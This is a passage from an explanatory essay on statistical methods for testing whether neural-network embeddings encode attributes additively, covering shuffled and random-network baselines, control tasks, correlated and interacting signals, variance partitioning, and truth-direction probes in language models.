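For the 14 groups by gender and age, it is between 0.80 and 0.94, depending on which shuffled value we use. For the 241 groups by gender, age and occupation, it is only 0.09 to 0.24. Both results beat every shuffled pairing and their raw cosines differ by less than 0.03, but the fit is good for the 14 groups and poor for the 241.

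Shuffled attributes can also predict worse than no attributes, because the model fits random patterns. For N items and an attribute matrix of rank r, their average squared error is at least about (N − 1)/(N − r) times the error from predicting the average of the other items. For the 14 groups, with rank 8, that factor is 13/6, or about 2.2. The true pairing probably passes the stricter test of beating the average-based prediction, because its error was 0.47, and dividing even the lowest shuffled error, 1.11, by 2.2 gives 0.51.

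The word experiment may not pass. With 278 words and 45 columns, the factor is about 1.19 if no columns are redundant. Dividing the lowest shuffled error, 44.06, by this factor gives 37.1, which is below the true error of 38.85. If these figures are squared distances, as the paper's formula suggests, the average word vector might predict a left-out word as well as the sum of its root and suffix vectors does. Guo and colleagues don't report this comparison.

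### How averaging improves the fit

Averaging items into groups makes the fit look better because individual differences cancel out. If k items vary independently around their group's true average, the variance of the observed average is 1/k of the variance of individual items.

Suppose gender and age have exactly additive effects that explain 4 per cent of the variance among individual viewers, and individual taste explains the other 96 per cent. Averaging over groups of 25 reduces the variance from individual taste to 96/25 = 3.84, so gender and age explain 4/(4 + 3.84), or 51 per cent, of the variance between group averages. In groups of 431, the average size of the 14 groups, they explain 95 per cent. The effect of gender and age on each viewer is the same in all three cases.

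The group score is useful for questions about groups. To measure how much the attributes reveal about individuals, an analyst can use the same attribute vectors to predict each viewer's own embedding.

### Does training make embeddings more additive?

Guo and colleagues used MultiBERTs, retrained versions of BERT with available checkpoints from earlier in training, to study the effect of training. They used the 90 averages for combinations of concepts and represented each sentence by the vector of the special marker at its start. Retrieval accuracy on shuffled data was about 0.04 throughout.

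| Training steps | Cosine, true pairing | Cosine, shuffled | Normalised score | Hits@5, true pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 20,000 | 0.879 | 0.772 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| 40,000 | 0.877 | 0.772 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 0.920 | 0.832 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.955 | 0.915 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.954 | 0.909 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

They conclude that additivity increases steadily with training because, after the first 20,000 steps, the true pairing's cosine similarity rises and the error falls from 65 to 21. But the cosine similarity for shuffled data rises too, because the sentence vectors increasingly point the same way. The normalised score jumps in the first 20,000 steps and then stays roughly flat. The error is also hard to interpret because it depends on the scale and spread of the vectors. It was 29 before training and 65 after 20,000 steps.

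Retrieval accuracy gives even less support for a steady increase. The untrained network finds the right group among its five nearest in 44 per cent of cases, the same as after a million steps. The untrained network's vectors are almost identical to each other, but the small differences between them still help to identify the concepts in a sentence. The table is therefore evidence of an early change in how the vectors are arranged, but not of a steady increase in additivity.

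The evidence that training matters is stronger for film viewers. Guo and colleagues found that correlations between viewers' attributes and embeddings were about 1.5 times as high after 300 passes through the ratings as after five. The table sizes didn't change, so a higher chance level can't explain the increase. Each viewer also starts with a random vector unrelated to age or gender, so any association must come from training. An untrained sentence model's output, by contrast, already depends on the words in the sentence.

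### Untrained networks

We can conclude that training created an association in a sentence model only if the model scores higher than networks with the same architecture but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using these networks in place of shuffled pairings in the p-value formula. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses using standard statistics.

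The paper applied this test to linear probes on BERT. Probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative beat random guessing at every layer, but they did not significantly beat probes on 100 randomly reset networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random networks only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is already in the word vectors that enter the network.

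Analysts can also randomise only part of a network. To test for knowledge of geography, the same paper kept the trained word vectors of a small language model and randomised its later layers. The word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in places' latitude and longitude, and the output of the random layers still explained 38 per cent. The trained final layers explained significantly more than the random ones, so training added something beyond the word vectors.

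Random networks also score well on some other measures. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal vectors as sums of a few features from a large set. Trained and random networks often got similar automatic scores for how easy their features were to explain. But features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific words or word fragments, while those from trained networks became less specific in later layers.

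Other tests do separate trained models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in the coordinates of three language models. Average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 for the random ones, where 0.5 is chance. With a threshold of 0.75, the method found none of the 175 features in two of the random models and 11 in the third.

The MultiBERT experiment includes only one untrained network, so it doesn't show how much the score of 0.44 depends on the particular random weights. Repeating the additive test on 100 random networks would measure this. The SBERT results need a separate comparison with random networks, because SBERT averages the vectors of all the words in a sentence instead of using the marker at the start.

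### Word counts and random labels

A word-count vector records how often each word in the vocabulary occurs in a sentence, with one coordinate per word. It requires no neural network, but it would get a perfect score on the 1,000 template sentences because each vector is exactly the sum of a subject part, a verb part, an object part and a constant part for words such as "the". SBERT's cosine similarity of 98.44 per cent is slightly lower, so the template experiment doesn't show that SBERT has learnt more than which words a sentence contains.

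*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a similar baseline for some of its probes. They must beat, by at least 10 percentage points, word counts that give more weight to rare words. The additive test on real dialogues could use the same rule, comparing each model's retrieval accuracy with that of word counts.

Control tasks check whether a method can do equally well with meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give each word a random label and keep that label wherever the word appears. A probe can then succeed only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), for example, a probe predicted a language model's final answers with 88 per cent accuracy, but an identical probe trained on random labels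 reached 28 per cent, no better than chance.

This baseline is harder to beat than shuffling whole sentences, because shuffling sentences also destroys the link between words and labels. An equivalent for the additive test would replace concepts such as "location" with arbitrary sets of words, and label each sentence by the sets its words belong to. If these meaningless attributes predicted the embeddings as well as the real concepts did, the test would be detecting words rather than concepts.

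Control tasks have two known weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they are unlike real language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same random label. The best strategy is therefore to memorise the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes read a random network instead of a trained one, so low selectivity may mean that the embedding makes words easy to tell apart rather than that the probe is too powerful.

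A shuffle can also preserve one known shortcut while breaking everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate successful from failed states as a language model worked through problems. Success depended partly on how far the model had got, so the control shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still beat the control probes by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the dialogue sentences, shuffling concepts only among sentences of the same length would show whether length explains part of the score.

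## What if the signals are correlated in the data?

When signals are correlated in the data, an embedding that stores only one of them can appear to store the others too. Suppose a collection has 40 red round items, 10 red square ones, 10 blue round ones and 40 blue square ones, so colour and shape have a correlation of 0.6. Suppose the embedding is s(1, −1), which is the running example without its colour part.

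The first coordinate has a correlation of 0.6 with colour, because 80 per cent of the red items are round. Correlations for shuffled pairings vary around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the true pairing will almost certainly have a higher correlation than all 100 shuffled ones. An additive test with colour as its only attribute would also be significant, with an average squared error of about 1.33, compared with 2.06 for shuffled data. Both tests correctly show that the embedding contains information about colour, but that information comes entirely from shape.

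Listing both attributes solves the problem in this case. For the first coordinate, least squares finds the weights b_c for colour and b_s for shape that satisfy

b_c + 0.6b_s = 0.6 and 0.6b_c + b_s = 1.

The solution is b_c = 0 and b_s = 1. Colour gets a weight of zero because red and blue items of the same shape have the same embedding. Shuffling colours only among items of the same shape would also show this, because the correlation would stay at 0.6 in every shuffle.

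### Partial correlation and variance partitioning

Partial correlation measures how closely two quantities are related after removing what a third can predict about each. For a coordinate u, the partial correlation with colour, controlling for shape, is

r(u, c | s) = (r_uc − r_us r_cs) / √((1 − r_us²)(1 − r_cs²)).

If u were exactly s, the partial correlation with colour, controlling for shape, would be 0/0, because nothing would be left of u after removing shape. If noise lowers the correlation between u and shape to 0.8, the correlation with colour is 0.48, and the numerator is 0.48 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The partial correlation with shape, controlling for colour, is 0.73.

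Variance partitioning compares how much variance the attributes explain separately and together. It is common in brain research, and *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* gives the formulas for two sets of features. Here R² is the share of variance explained:

- unique to colour = R²(both) − R²(shape)
- unique to shape = R²(both) − R²(colour)
- shared = R²(colour) + R²(shape) − R²(both)

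For the 100 items, three different embeddings give:

| Embedding | R², colour | R², shape | R², both | Unique to colour | Unique to shape | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s(1, −1) | 0.36 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| c(2, 1) + s(1, −1) | 0.84 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| c − s | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.60 |

The last row shows that the "shared" part can be negative, so it isn't literally a share. Most red items are round, so the effects of colour and shape on c − s usually cancel. Each attribute therefore predicts little alone, even though the two together predict c − s completely, which statisticians call suppression. *Representational structure of perceived food attributes in human occipitotemporal cortex* relies mainly on the unique parts because the signs of the shared parts are hard to interpret when predictors are strongly correlated.

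No analysis of the same data can determine which attribute the shared part belongs to. Let e be the part of shape that colour doesn't predict, so that s = 0.6c + e. The embedding s(1, −1) can also be written as (0.6c + e)(1, −1). The shared 36 per cent counts as shape in the first expression and as colour in the second. Both expressions give the same vector for every item, so more items of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them.

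Some methods divide the shared part by a rule. The Shapley decomposition adds the predictors in every possible order and averages how much each one raises R². *Sex differences in factors associated with cannabis use among emerging adults* applies it to survey data. For the embedding s(1, −1), the decomposition assigns 18 per cent of the variance to colour and 82 per cent to shape, even though colour has a weight of zero. The division is a convention and doesn't show how the embedding works.

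### When the real signal is missing from the list

Regression can separate colour from shape only if both are in the attribute matrix. If we leave shape out when testing the full example, the estimated vector for red is (2, 1) + 0.6(1, −1) = (2.6, 0.4) instead of (2, 1). Leaving out an attribute can also hide a signal. In this collection, a coordinate equal to 3c − 5s has no correlation with colour, because the shape part cancels the colour part on average.

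A single unlisted signal can look like two listed ones. Suppose the items come from two factories. One makes mostly red and mostly round items, and the other makes mostly blue and mostly square ones. About 89 per cent of each factory's items have its usual colour, and about 89 per cent have its usual shape, independently of colour. This produces the same 40-10-10-40 pattern. If the embedding stores only the factory, colour and shape each explain 60 per cent of its variance, and together they explain 75 per cent. Colour and shape therefore each have a unique part of 15 per cent, although the embedding stores neither.

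*Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* describes a similar problem. A small region of the brain might respond half to concepts and half to sound, or entirely to one feature correlated with both. The paper uses variance partitioning to distinguish these cases, but the factory example shows that this can fail when the correlated feature isn't among the features tested. The correlation test offers some protection, because the factory signal can produce only one component above chance.

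Inaccurate labels have a similar effect. If 10 per cent of the shape labels are wrong at random, regressing the shape-only embedding on both attributes gives colour a weight of 0.28 instead of 0. This is a concern for the film data because, according to IEEE DataPort's *MovieLens 1m*, viewers gave their demographic details voluntarily and nobody checked them.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how well a probe can detect a concept using features correlated with it. They trained linear probes to detect 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, from the internal vectors of an image-recognition network. For each concept, they collected 50 images that the probe wrongly classified as containing it, then trained a second probe to distinguish these from other images without the concept. The second probe's training data contained no examples of the concept,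 but it detected the concept with an average accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the first probe and 50 per cent for guessing.

The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions for sinks and toilets, which often appear together. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a normal probe's accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the concept. Some similarity was inevitable, because the first probe's mistakes were used to train the second. Some of those mistakes may also involve features that belong to the concept, as when a cow has legs like a horse's. Even so, 81 per cent accuracy doesn't prove that a probe has found the concept itself.

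Removing an attribute from a model's input doesn't remove the other inputs that correlate with it. In *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias*, Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied a podcast recommender at Spotify. Its embeddings were significantly associated with users' gender whether or not the model received gender as an input. Listening habits are a likely source, since they can differ by gender.

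### Film viewers and theatre names

Age and occupation overlap by definition in the film data. The data set's description, which Sinbad2 also hosts, lists seven age bands and 21 occupations, including "K-12 student", "college/grad student" and "retired". Guo and colleagues' table has no columns for occupation, so some of the weight their correlation test gave to "age 18" (ages 18 to 24) may reflect being a student.

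The additive test uses 14 groups of viewers, one for each combination of gender and age, so gender and age are uncorrelated in that table even if they are correlated among the 6,040 viewers. Occupation can still affect the results, because each group's average embedding reflects its members' jobs. Grouping by occupation as well creates 2 × 7 × 21 = 294 possible groups, but only 241 occur. The missing ones probably include combinations such as retired people under 18, so age and occupation remain correlated in the larger table.

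For sentences, Guo and colleagues suggest that a theatre's name may reveal its location, and that such imprecise labels may partly explain why retrieval accuracy varies between layers and training stages. Without "in Newark", for example, the request for a film at the AMC NewPark would lose its "location" label, but a model that had learnt where the theatre is might still encode its location. Least squares would then include some of the location signal in the vector for "theatre name". Guo and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it could be tested by replacing the real theatre names with invented ones.

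### Unstable attribute vectors

Even with a complete and accurate list, strong correlation makes attribute vectors hard to estimate. The variance inflation factor measures this effect. It is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of an attribute's variance that the other attributes explain. Its square root is the factor by which correlation increases the standard error, the typical sampling error, of the attribute's weight. In a collection like the 40-10-10-40 one but with other correlations, it takes these values:

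| Correlation | Mismatched items per 1,000 | Variance inflation factor | Increase in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 25 | 10.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 50.3 | 7.1 |

Only the mismatched items, the red square and blue round ones, can show which effects belong to colour and which to shape. At a correlation of 0.99, five items in 1,000 are mismatched, so replacing one or two of them could change both attribute vectors substantially. *Brain rhythms define distinct interaction networks with differential dependence on anatomy* treats variance inflation factors between 2.5 and 5 as indicating moderate correlation.

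The additive test's average score can hide this instability. If the vector for red is too long in some direction, the vector for round tends to be too short there, so the errors largely cancel for a red round item but add up for a red square one. The sampling error of the prediction is about 1.6 times as large for mismatched items, such as the red square one, as for the others when the correlation is 0.6, and about 10 times as large when it is 0.99. Mismatched items are also rare, so they hardly affect the average.

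### Combinations that never occur

If every red item is round and every blue item is square, the data determine only the sum of each item's color and shape vectors. In the running example, red plus round must be (3, 0), and any split of that sum fits equally well. The pseudo-inverse splits it evenly, giving (1.5, 0) to both red and round, and (−1.5, 0) to both blue and square. Testing on one left-out item at a time still gives a perfect score if there are several items of each kind. But the predicted embedding of a red square item is (0, 0), and its true embedding is (1, 2).

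If only one combination is missing, the other three determine the attribute vectors but can't be used to check additivity. Any three points fit an additive pattern exactly, even three from the non-additive embedding (c, cs). The prediction for the fourth combination therefore depends entirely on the assumption that the signals add.

Missing combinations are common in larger tables. In the dialogue data, each sentence has three or four of 47 concepts, but only 90 of the 194,580 possible sets occur. Many of the missing sets would make no sense in a conversation, so collecting more dialogues wouldn't supply them.

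### Models trained on correlated data

So far, we have considered correlation in the items used for testing. If the training data also contain it, it can change the embedding itself. Träuble, Creager and colleagues studied this in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2020), using variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Designers of these networks often want each number to represent one property. The team trained 4,260 models, mostly without labels, on images in which two properties were correlated to varying degrees.

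In one set of images, the correlated properties were an object's size and the viewing angle. The team scored how hard each pair of properties was to separate in the compressed numbers, with higher scores meaning harder:

| Correlation in training | Size and viewing angle | Median of uncorrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| strong | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| weak | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| none | 0.08 | 0.08 |

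The effect was smaller in two other sets of images, where the score rose from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20. When size and angle were strongly correlated in the first set, one number typically represented the two increasing together, and another represented departures from that pattern. Träuble and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for this mixing. These models treat their compressed numbers as independent, so if one represented size and another angle, the model would generate every combination of the two, including those that are rare or absent in the data. The model can match the data exactly only by mixing size and angle.

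This mixing was often easy to undo. A linear regression fitted to 100 labelled images reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17 for strong correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 for medium correlation. In those cases, the coordinates mixed the two properties, but linear combinations of the coordinates could largely recover each one. Linear regression failed in some other cases, for instance when a property such as colour had no natural order.

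Requiring the parts of an embedding to be independent would be a mistake when the signals are correlated. If colour and shape are correlated, a part that stores colour perfectly and a part that stores shape perfectly must be correlated too. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that this holds even when training uses labels for every property. It proposes conditional independence instead. Among items of the same colour, for example, the colour part should carry no information about the shape part. Models trained this way performed better when the correlation changed.

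*Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues, 2025) used partial correlation to study pairs of related facts in language models, such as the years a person was born and started work. The researchers trained linear predictors on the models' internal vectors for questions about one fact, then applied them to questions about another. In Llama 3.1 8B, the predictor trained on the year people started work predicted birth years better than the one trained on birth years.

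The work predictor's correlation with the start of work was below 0.2 after controlling for birth year, while its correlation with birth year was above 0.4 after controlling for the start of work. With the same controls, the birth-year predictor correlated more strongly with birth year (above 0.3) than with the start of work (below 0.2). Takagi and colleagues conclude that the model encodes birth year more strongly and mixes the start of work with it. But each predictor's correlation with the other fact comes from questions about that other fact, so it may partly reflect a general direction for whatever year the question asks about.

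Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, kept two language models fixed and varied only the data for the probes. They generated 382,459 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then repeated some of them to correlate positive sentiment with science. The correlation between the probes' outputs and the true labels held steady until the correlation between these two concepts reached about 0.5, then fell. A correlation of 0.6 in the data may therefore already affect probes, though these sentences came from a simple grammar and varied in only four ways.

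### Breaking the correlation

The most reliable remedy is a balanced, or factorial, data set, such as Guo and colleagues' template sentences, in which every combination occurs equally often. But such sentences are artificial, and the number of combinations grows quickly. For example, 47 yes-or-no concepts have about 141 trillion combinations. Researchers also can't create film viewers with the combinations of traits they need.

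An analyst can balance existing data by discarding or reweighting items. Keeping 10 of each kind from the 100 coloured shapes removes the correlation but loses 60 items. Reweighting keeps all 100 and counts each red square and blue round item four times. This estimates the colour vector as precisely as 64 balanced items would, but an unusual or mislabelled item among those reweighted also counts four times. Grouping the film viewers is also reweighting, because a group of five viewers counts as much as a group of 500. None of these methods can supply a missing combination or balance an attribute that nobody recorded.

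Matched pairs differ in one attribute and agree on the rest, so the difference between their embeddings is due to that attribute alone. If no item is used twice, the 100 items give only 20 pairs that differ just in colour. Real people can be matched only on recorded attributes. Changing one word in a sentence can produce a pair directly. Träuble and colleagues trained 360 models on pairs of images that differed in one property, and these models often separated the properties perfectly despite the correlation. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, a method trained on differences between pairs of sentences scored steadily even when the correlation reached 1, though ordinary probes scored higher at correlations up to 0.9.

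The last remedy is to fit a probe or an additive model on the original data and test it on data where the correlation is absent or reversed. With the shape-only embedding, a probe that labels round items red is right for 80 per cent of the original 100 items, 50 per cent of balanced data, and 20 per cent of a collection in which 80 of the 100 items are mismatched. With the full example, the direction (1, 1) gives the right colour for every item in all three collections. Such a test needs enough mismatched items, and the few in a real data set may be unusual in other ways. In the film data, for instance, a retired viewer under 18 probably gave a false age or occupation.

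## What if the signals interact instead of adding?

Signals such as colour and shape can be independent across a collection of items and still not combine additively in the embedding. This happens when they interact, meaning that the effect of one on the embedding depends on the value of the other. For example, "hot" usually adds information about temperature to a noun, but not in "hot dog".

### An interaction in the small example

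Suppose the embedding of the four coloured shapes is

c(2, 1) + s(1, −1) + cs·w, with w = (0, 1).

The product cs is 1 for the red round and blue square items and −1 for the other two. The new term therefore moves the first pair up by one and the second pair down by one. Changing round to square now moves a red item by (−2, 0) but a blue item by (−2, 4). The additive test gives these results:

| Item | Embedding | Fit to all four items | Prediction when left out |
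|---|---|---|---|
| red, round | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (3, −3) |
| red, square | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 5) |
| blue, round | (−1, −3) | (−1, −2) | (−1, 1) |
| blue, square | (−3, 1) | (−3, 0) | (−3, −3) |

The fit to all four items misses each point by w, because cs is uncorrelated with c and s, so least squares can't reproduce any of it. The leave-one-out prediction misses by 4w. To predict the red round item, we add the red square and blue round items and subtract the blue square item. Their interaction terms combine to −w − w − w = −3w, but the true term is +w.

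The true pairing still has a lower squared error (16) than the shuffled pairings that fit differently (32 or 80). But predicting each item from the average of the other three, without using colour or shape, gives an even lower error of 14.2.

As with (c, cs), the separate effects can be enough for the true pairing to fit better than shuffled pairings in a larger collection, even if the interaction accounts for most of the variance. With 25 items of each kind and w = (0, 5), the interaction makes up 25/32, or 78 per cent, of the variance. The additive test has a squared error of about 26.6 on the true pairing and an average of 33.3 on shuffled pairings. Fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 would fit as well as the true pairing.

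### An embedding that stores only the product

Suppose the embedding is only cs·w. Colour and shape together determine the vector exactly, but neither test detects this. With 25 items of each kind, every correlation between an attribute and a coordinate is 0, so the canonical correlation is also 0. In the additive test, leaving out an item shifts the average of the remaining embeddings slightly in the opposite direction. Every prediction therefore points directly away from the true embedding, with a cosine similarity of −1, the lowest possible value.

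This complete failure depends on the collection being balanced. If 75 of the 100 items are red and half of each colour are round, cs has a correlation of 0.5 with shape. The correlation test would then find a shape signal, because cs and s are the same for most items.

Both tests would work perfectly if the attribute matrix had a column for cs, but an analyst has to think of adding it. The 47 concepts in the dialogue sentences form 1,081 pairs. Only 90 combinations of concepts occur, so the matrix can't have more than 90 independent columns, and the tests can't distinguish most of the pairwise interactions. Adding columns also weakens the additive test. With a cs column, the four coloured shapes fit perfectly whatever their embeddings are, and leaving one shape out gives three equations for four unknowns.

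### Splitting the variance

Analysis of variance measures the interaction directly. It groups the embeddings by color and shape and averages each group. The effect of red is the average of the red groups minus the overall average, and likewise for each shape. The interaction is what remains of a group's average after subtracting the overall average and both effects. If all groups are the same size, the squared lengths of the effects, interactions and differences within groups, summed over all embeddings, equal the total squared distance from the overall average.

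Suppose the collection has 25 items of each kind, w is (0, 1) again, and random noise with a total variance of 4 moves each item away from its group's position. The expected results are:

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 504 | 1 | 504 |
| shape | 204 | 1 | 204 |
| interaction | 104 | 1 | 104 |
| differences within groups | 384 | 96 | 4 |

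The degrees of freedom are the number of independent ways each part can vary, and the mean square is the sum of squares divided by that number. If there were no interaction, the interaction mean square would be about the same as the within-group mean square, but here it is 26 times as large.

The comparison needs more than one item per combination. With only one, there are no differences within a combination to estimate noise from, so a departure from additivity could be an interaction or just noise. Guo and colleagues used group averages, which give only one item per combination, but their original data would allow this analysis. The 6,040 viewers in 14 groups give 6 degrees of freedom for the interaction between gender and age and 6,026 for differences within groups. The template sentences don't need repeats because their embeddings have no noise, but trying other templates would show whether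 an interaction depends on the wording.

The table above sums the squares over all coordinates. Multivariate analysis of variance also accounts for correlations between coordinates. It replaces each sum of squares with a matrix and compares the interaction matrix H with the within-group matrix E, for example by calculating det(E)/det(E + H). This requires at least as many within-group degrees of freedom as coordinates. The dialogue sentences have 2,458 − 90 = 2,368 degrees of freedom, which is enough for SBERT's 384 coordinates but not for Llama's 4,096.

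When groups differ in size, the effects of colour and shape can overlap, so the sums of squares for colour, shape and their interaction may no longer add up to the total. The interaction's sum of squares is then the squared error of the additive fit minus the squared error of a fit that gives each group its own average.

### A shuffle for the interaction

The usual shuffle is unsuitable here because it destroys the effects of colour and shape along with the interaction. Shuffling shapes only among items of the same colour preserves the colour effect but still destroys the shape effect. The Freedman–Lane method solves this by shuffling the errors of the additive fit:

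1. Fit the additive model to all items, and keep its predictions and errors.
2. Randomly reassign the error vectors to the items, keeping each vector whole, and add them to the predictions.
3. Recalculate the ratio of the interaction's mean square to the one within groups.
4. Repeat many times and count how often the ratio is at least as high as in the real data.

In the example, the interaction sum of squares averages about 5 in the shuffled data, compared with 104 in the real data. The method is approximate, and it can mislead if some groups are much more spread out than others. In a large collection, even a tiny interaction can be significant, so the interaction's share of the variance between groups also matters. Without noise, that share is 1/8 in the example.

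Processing the embeddings can also create an interaction. If we add (4, 0) to every point of the original, additive example and then scale each vector to length 1, the interaction accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. Guo and colleagues scaled the embeddings from each SBERT layer to length 1, which may have made them slightly less additive.

### Interactions inside trained networks

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, used analysis of variance on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The networks read sequences of symbols, each generated by one of three hidden rules, and predicted the next symbol. In one experiment, each rule was a loaded die, so the current roll had no influence on the next. In another, each rule was a Markov chain, a table giving the chances of every next symbol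 after every current one. The interaction between the rule and the current symbol made up these shares of the variance between groups:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Markov chains | < 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.125 | 0.420 | 0.512 |

The difference makes sense, because only the Markov chains require the network to combine the rule with the current symbol. When Yan and colleagues added the network's output scores to the regression, the scores accounted for almost all of the interaction in the late layers. They conclude that the rule and symbol don't genuinely interact. But the correct output for a Markov chain depends on that combination, so adding the output scores is like adding a column for cs. It gives the interaction its own term but doesn't make the embedding a sum of the original attributes.

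Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the internal vectors of larger language models into an overall average, a vector for the position in the text, a vector for the text itself and a remainder. On one collection of web pages, the position and text vectors were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.05 for GPT-2 and 0.19 for Llama 2. This doesn't show that position and text together account for the whole embedding. Each text has only one vector at each position, so the remainder mixes any interaction between position and text with everything else, including the effect of the particular word at that position.

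### Truth and negation

Linear probes can often tell from a language model's internal vectors whether a statement is true. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that a classifier trained on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", failed on statements with "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this failure with an interaction. They model the vector of a statement as

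a = μ + τt_G + τpt_P.

Here τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The average μ depends on the topic and on whether the statements are negated. The general truth direction t_G has the same effect in affirmative and negated statements. The effect of the polarity-sensitive direction t_P reverses with negation, so t_P has the same role as w in the colour-and-shape example.

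The product τp indicates whether the claim would be true without the "not". For example, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both have τp = 1. The same embedding would therefore be additive if we instead used as attributes the truth of the whole statement and the truth of the claim without the "not".

The equation shows when a probe will fail. Going from false to true moves an affirmative statement along t_G + t_P and a negated one along t_G − t_P. If a probe reads along t_G + t_P, its response to truth in negated statements is proportional to

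(t_G − t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

The probe works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P, can't separate true ones from false ones if the two vectors are equally long, and gives reversed answers if t_P is longer.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, using statements about six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements. On topics left out of the fit, t_G classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately, while t_P alone was accurate for affirmative statements but wrong about nearly all negated ones. They then built a classifier from t_G and a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. On unseen topics it was right 93.9 per cent of the time, no better than ordinary logistic regression trained on both kinds of statement (94.5 per cent). It did better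 than logistic regression on 104 replies that the model gave in role-playing scenarios, some of them lies (95 per cent against 79 per cent). Their later conference slides give 93.8 per cent for such scenarios.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) repeats the analysis at every layer of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38 per cent of the variance related to truth and t_G only 9 per cent. At layer 12, each explained about 33 per cent, and in later layers t_G explained more than t_P. A probe trained on affirmative statements almost perfectly reversed the answers for negated ones in layers 4 to 10, but worked well on them in the middle layers, as the formula predicts. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing. The early layers may already encode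 the association between Paris and France, with the effect of "not" coming later.

Truth may interact with other properties too. Bürger and colleagues could still separate true from false statements about cities after removing both directions, which suggests that some features track truth only within a topic. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on bare statements transferred poorly when the prompt first asked the model whether the statement was correct. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether t_G might be a mixture of features, such as one that reverses for French text. The person who replied agreed that nobody could rule this out without testing every possible change in the data, but cited the direction's success in several new settings.

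In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why models separate true from false statements. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, so distinguishing true from false helped the model predict the text.

### The circle of weekdays

Some signals need several dimensions but don't consist of several simpler signals. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. The additive test can handle this because it gives each weekday its own vector, and those vectors can form any shape.

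The correlation test is easier to misread, because one signal can produce two components. Suppose the embedding places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle and the attribute matrix has a column for each day. Both canonical correlations are then 1. The two components are the horizontal and vertical positions on the circle, but the only signal is the weekday. Two components above chance are therefore evidence of two signals only if one attribute with many values can't explain both.

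Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are their example of a separable pair. Dog breeds, each with an axis of its own, are an example of a mixture of features that don't occur together. Because real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, the team uses two scores for points in a plane:

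- The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, so 0 means that they are independent.
- The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. It is high when one part is often inactive.

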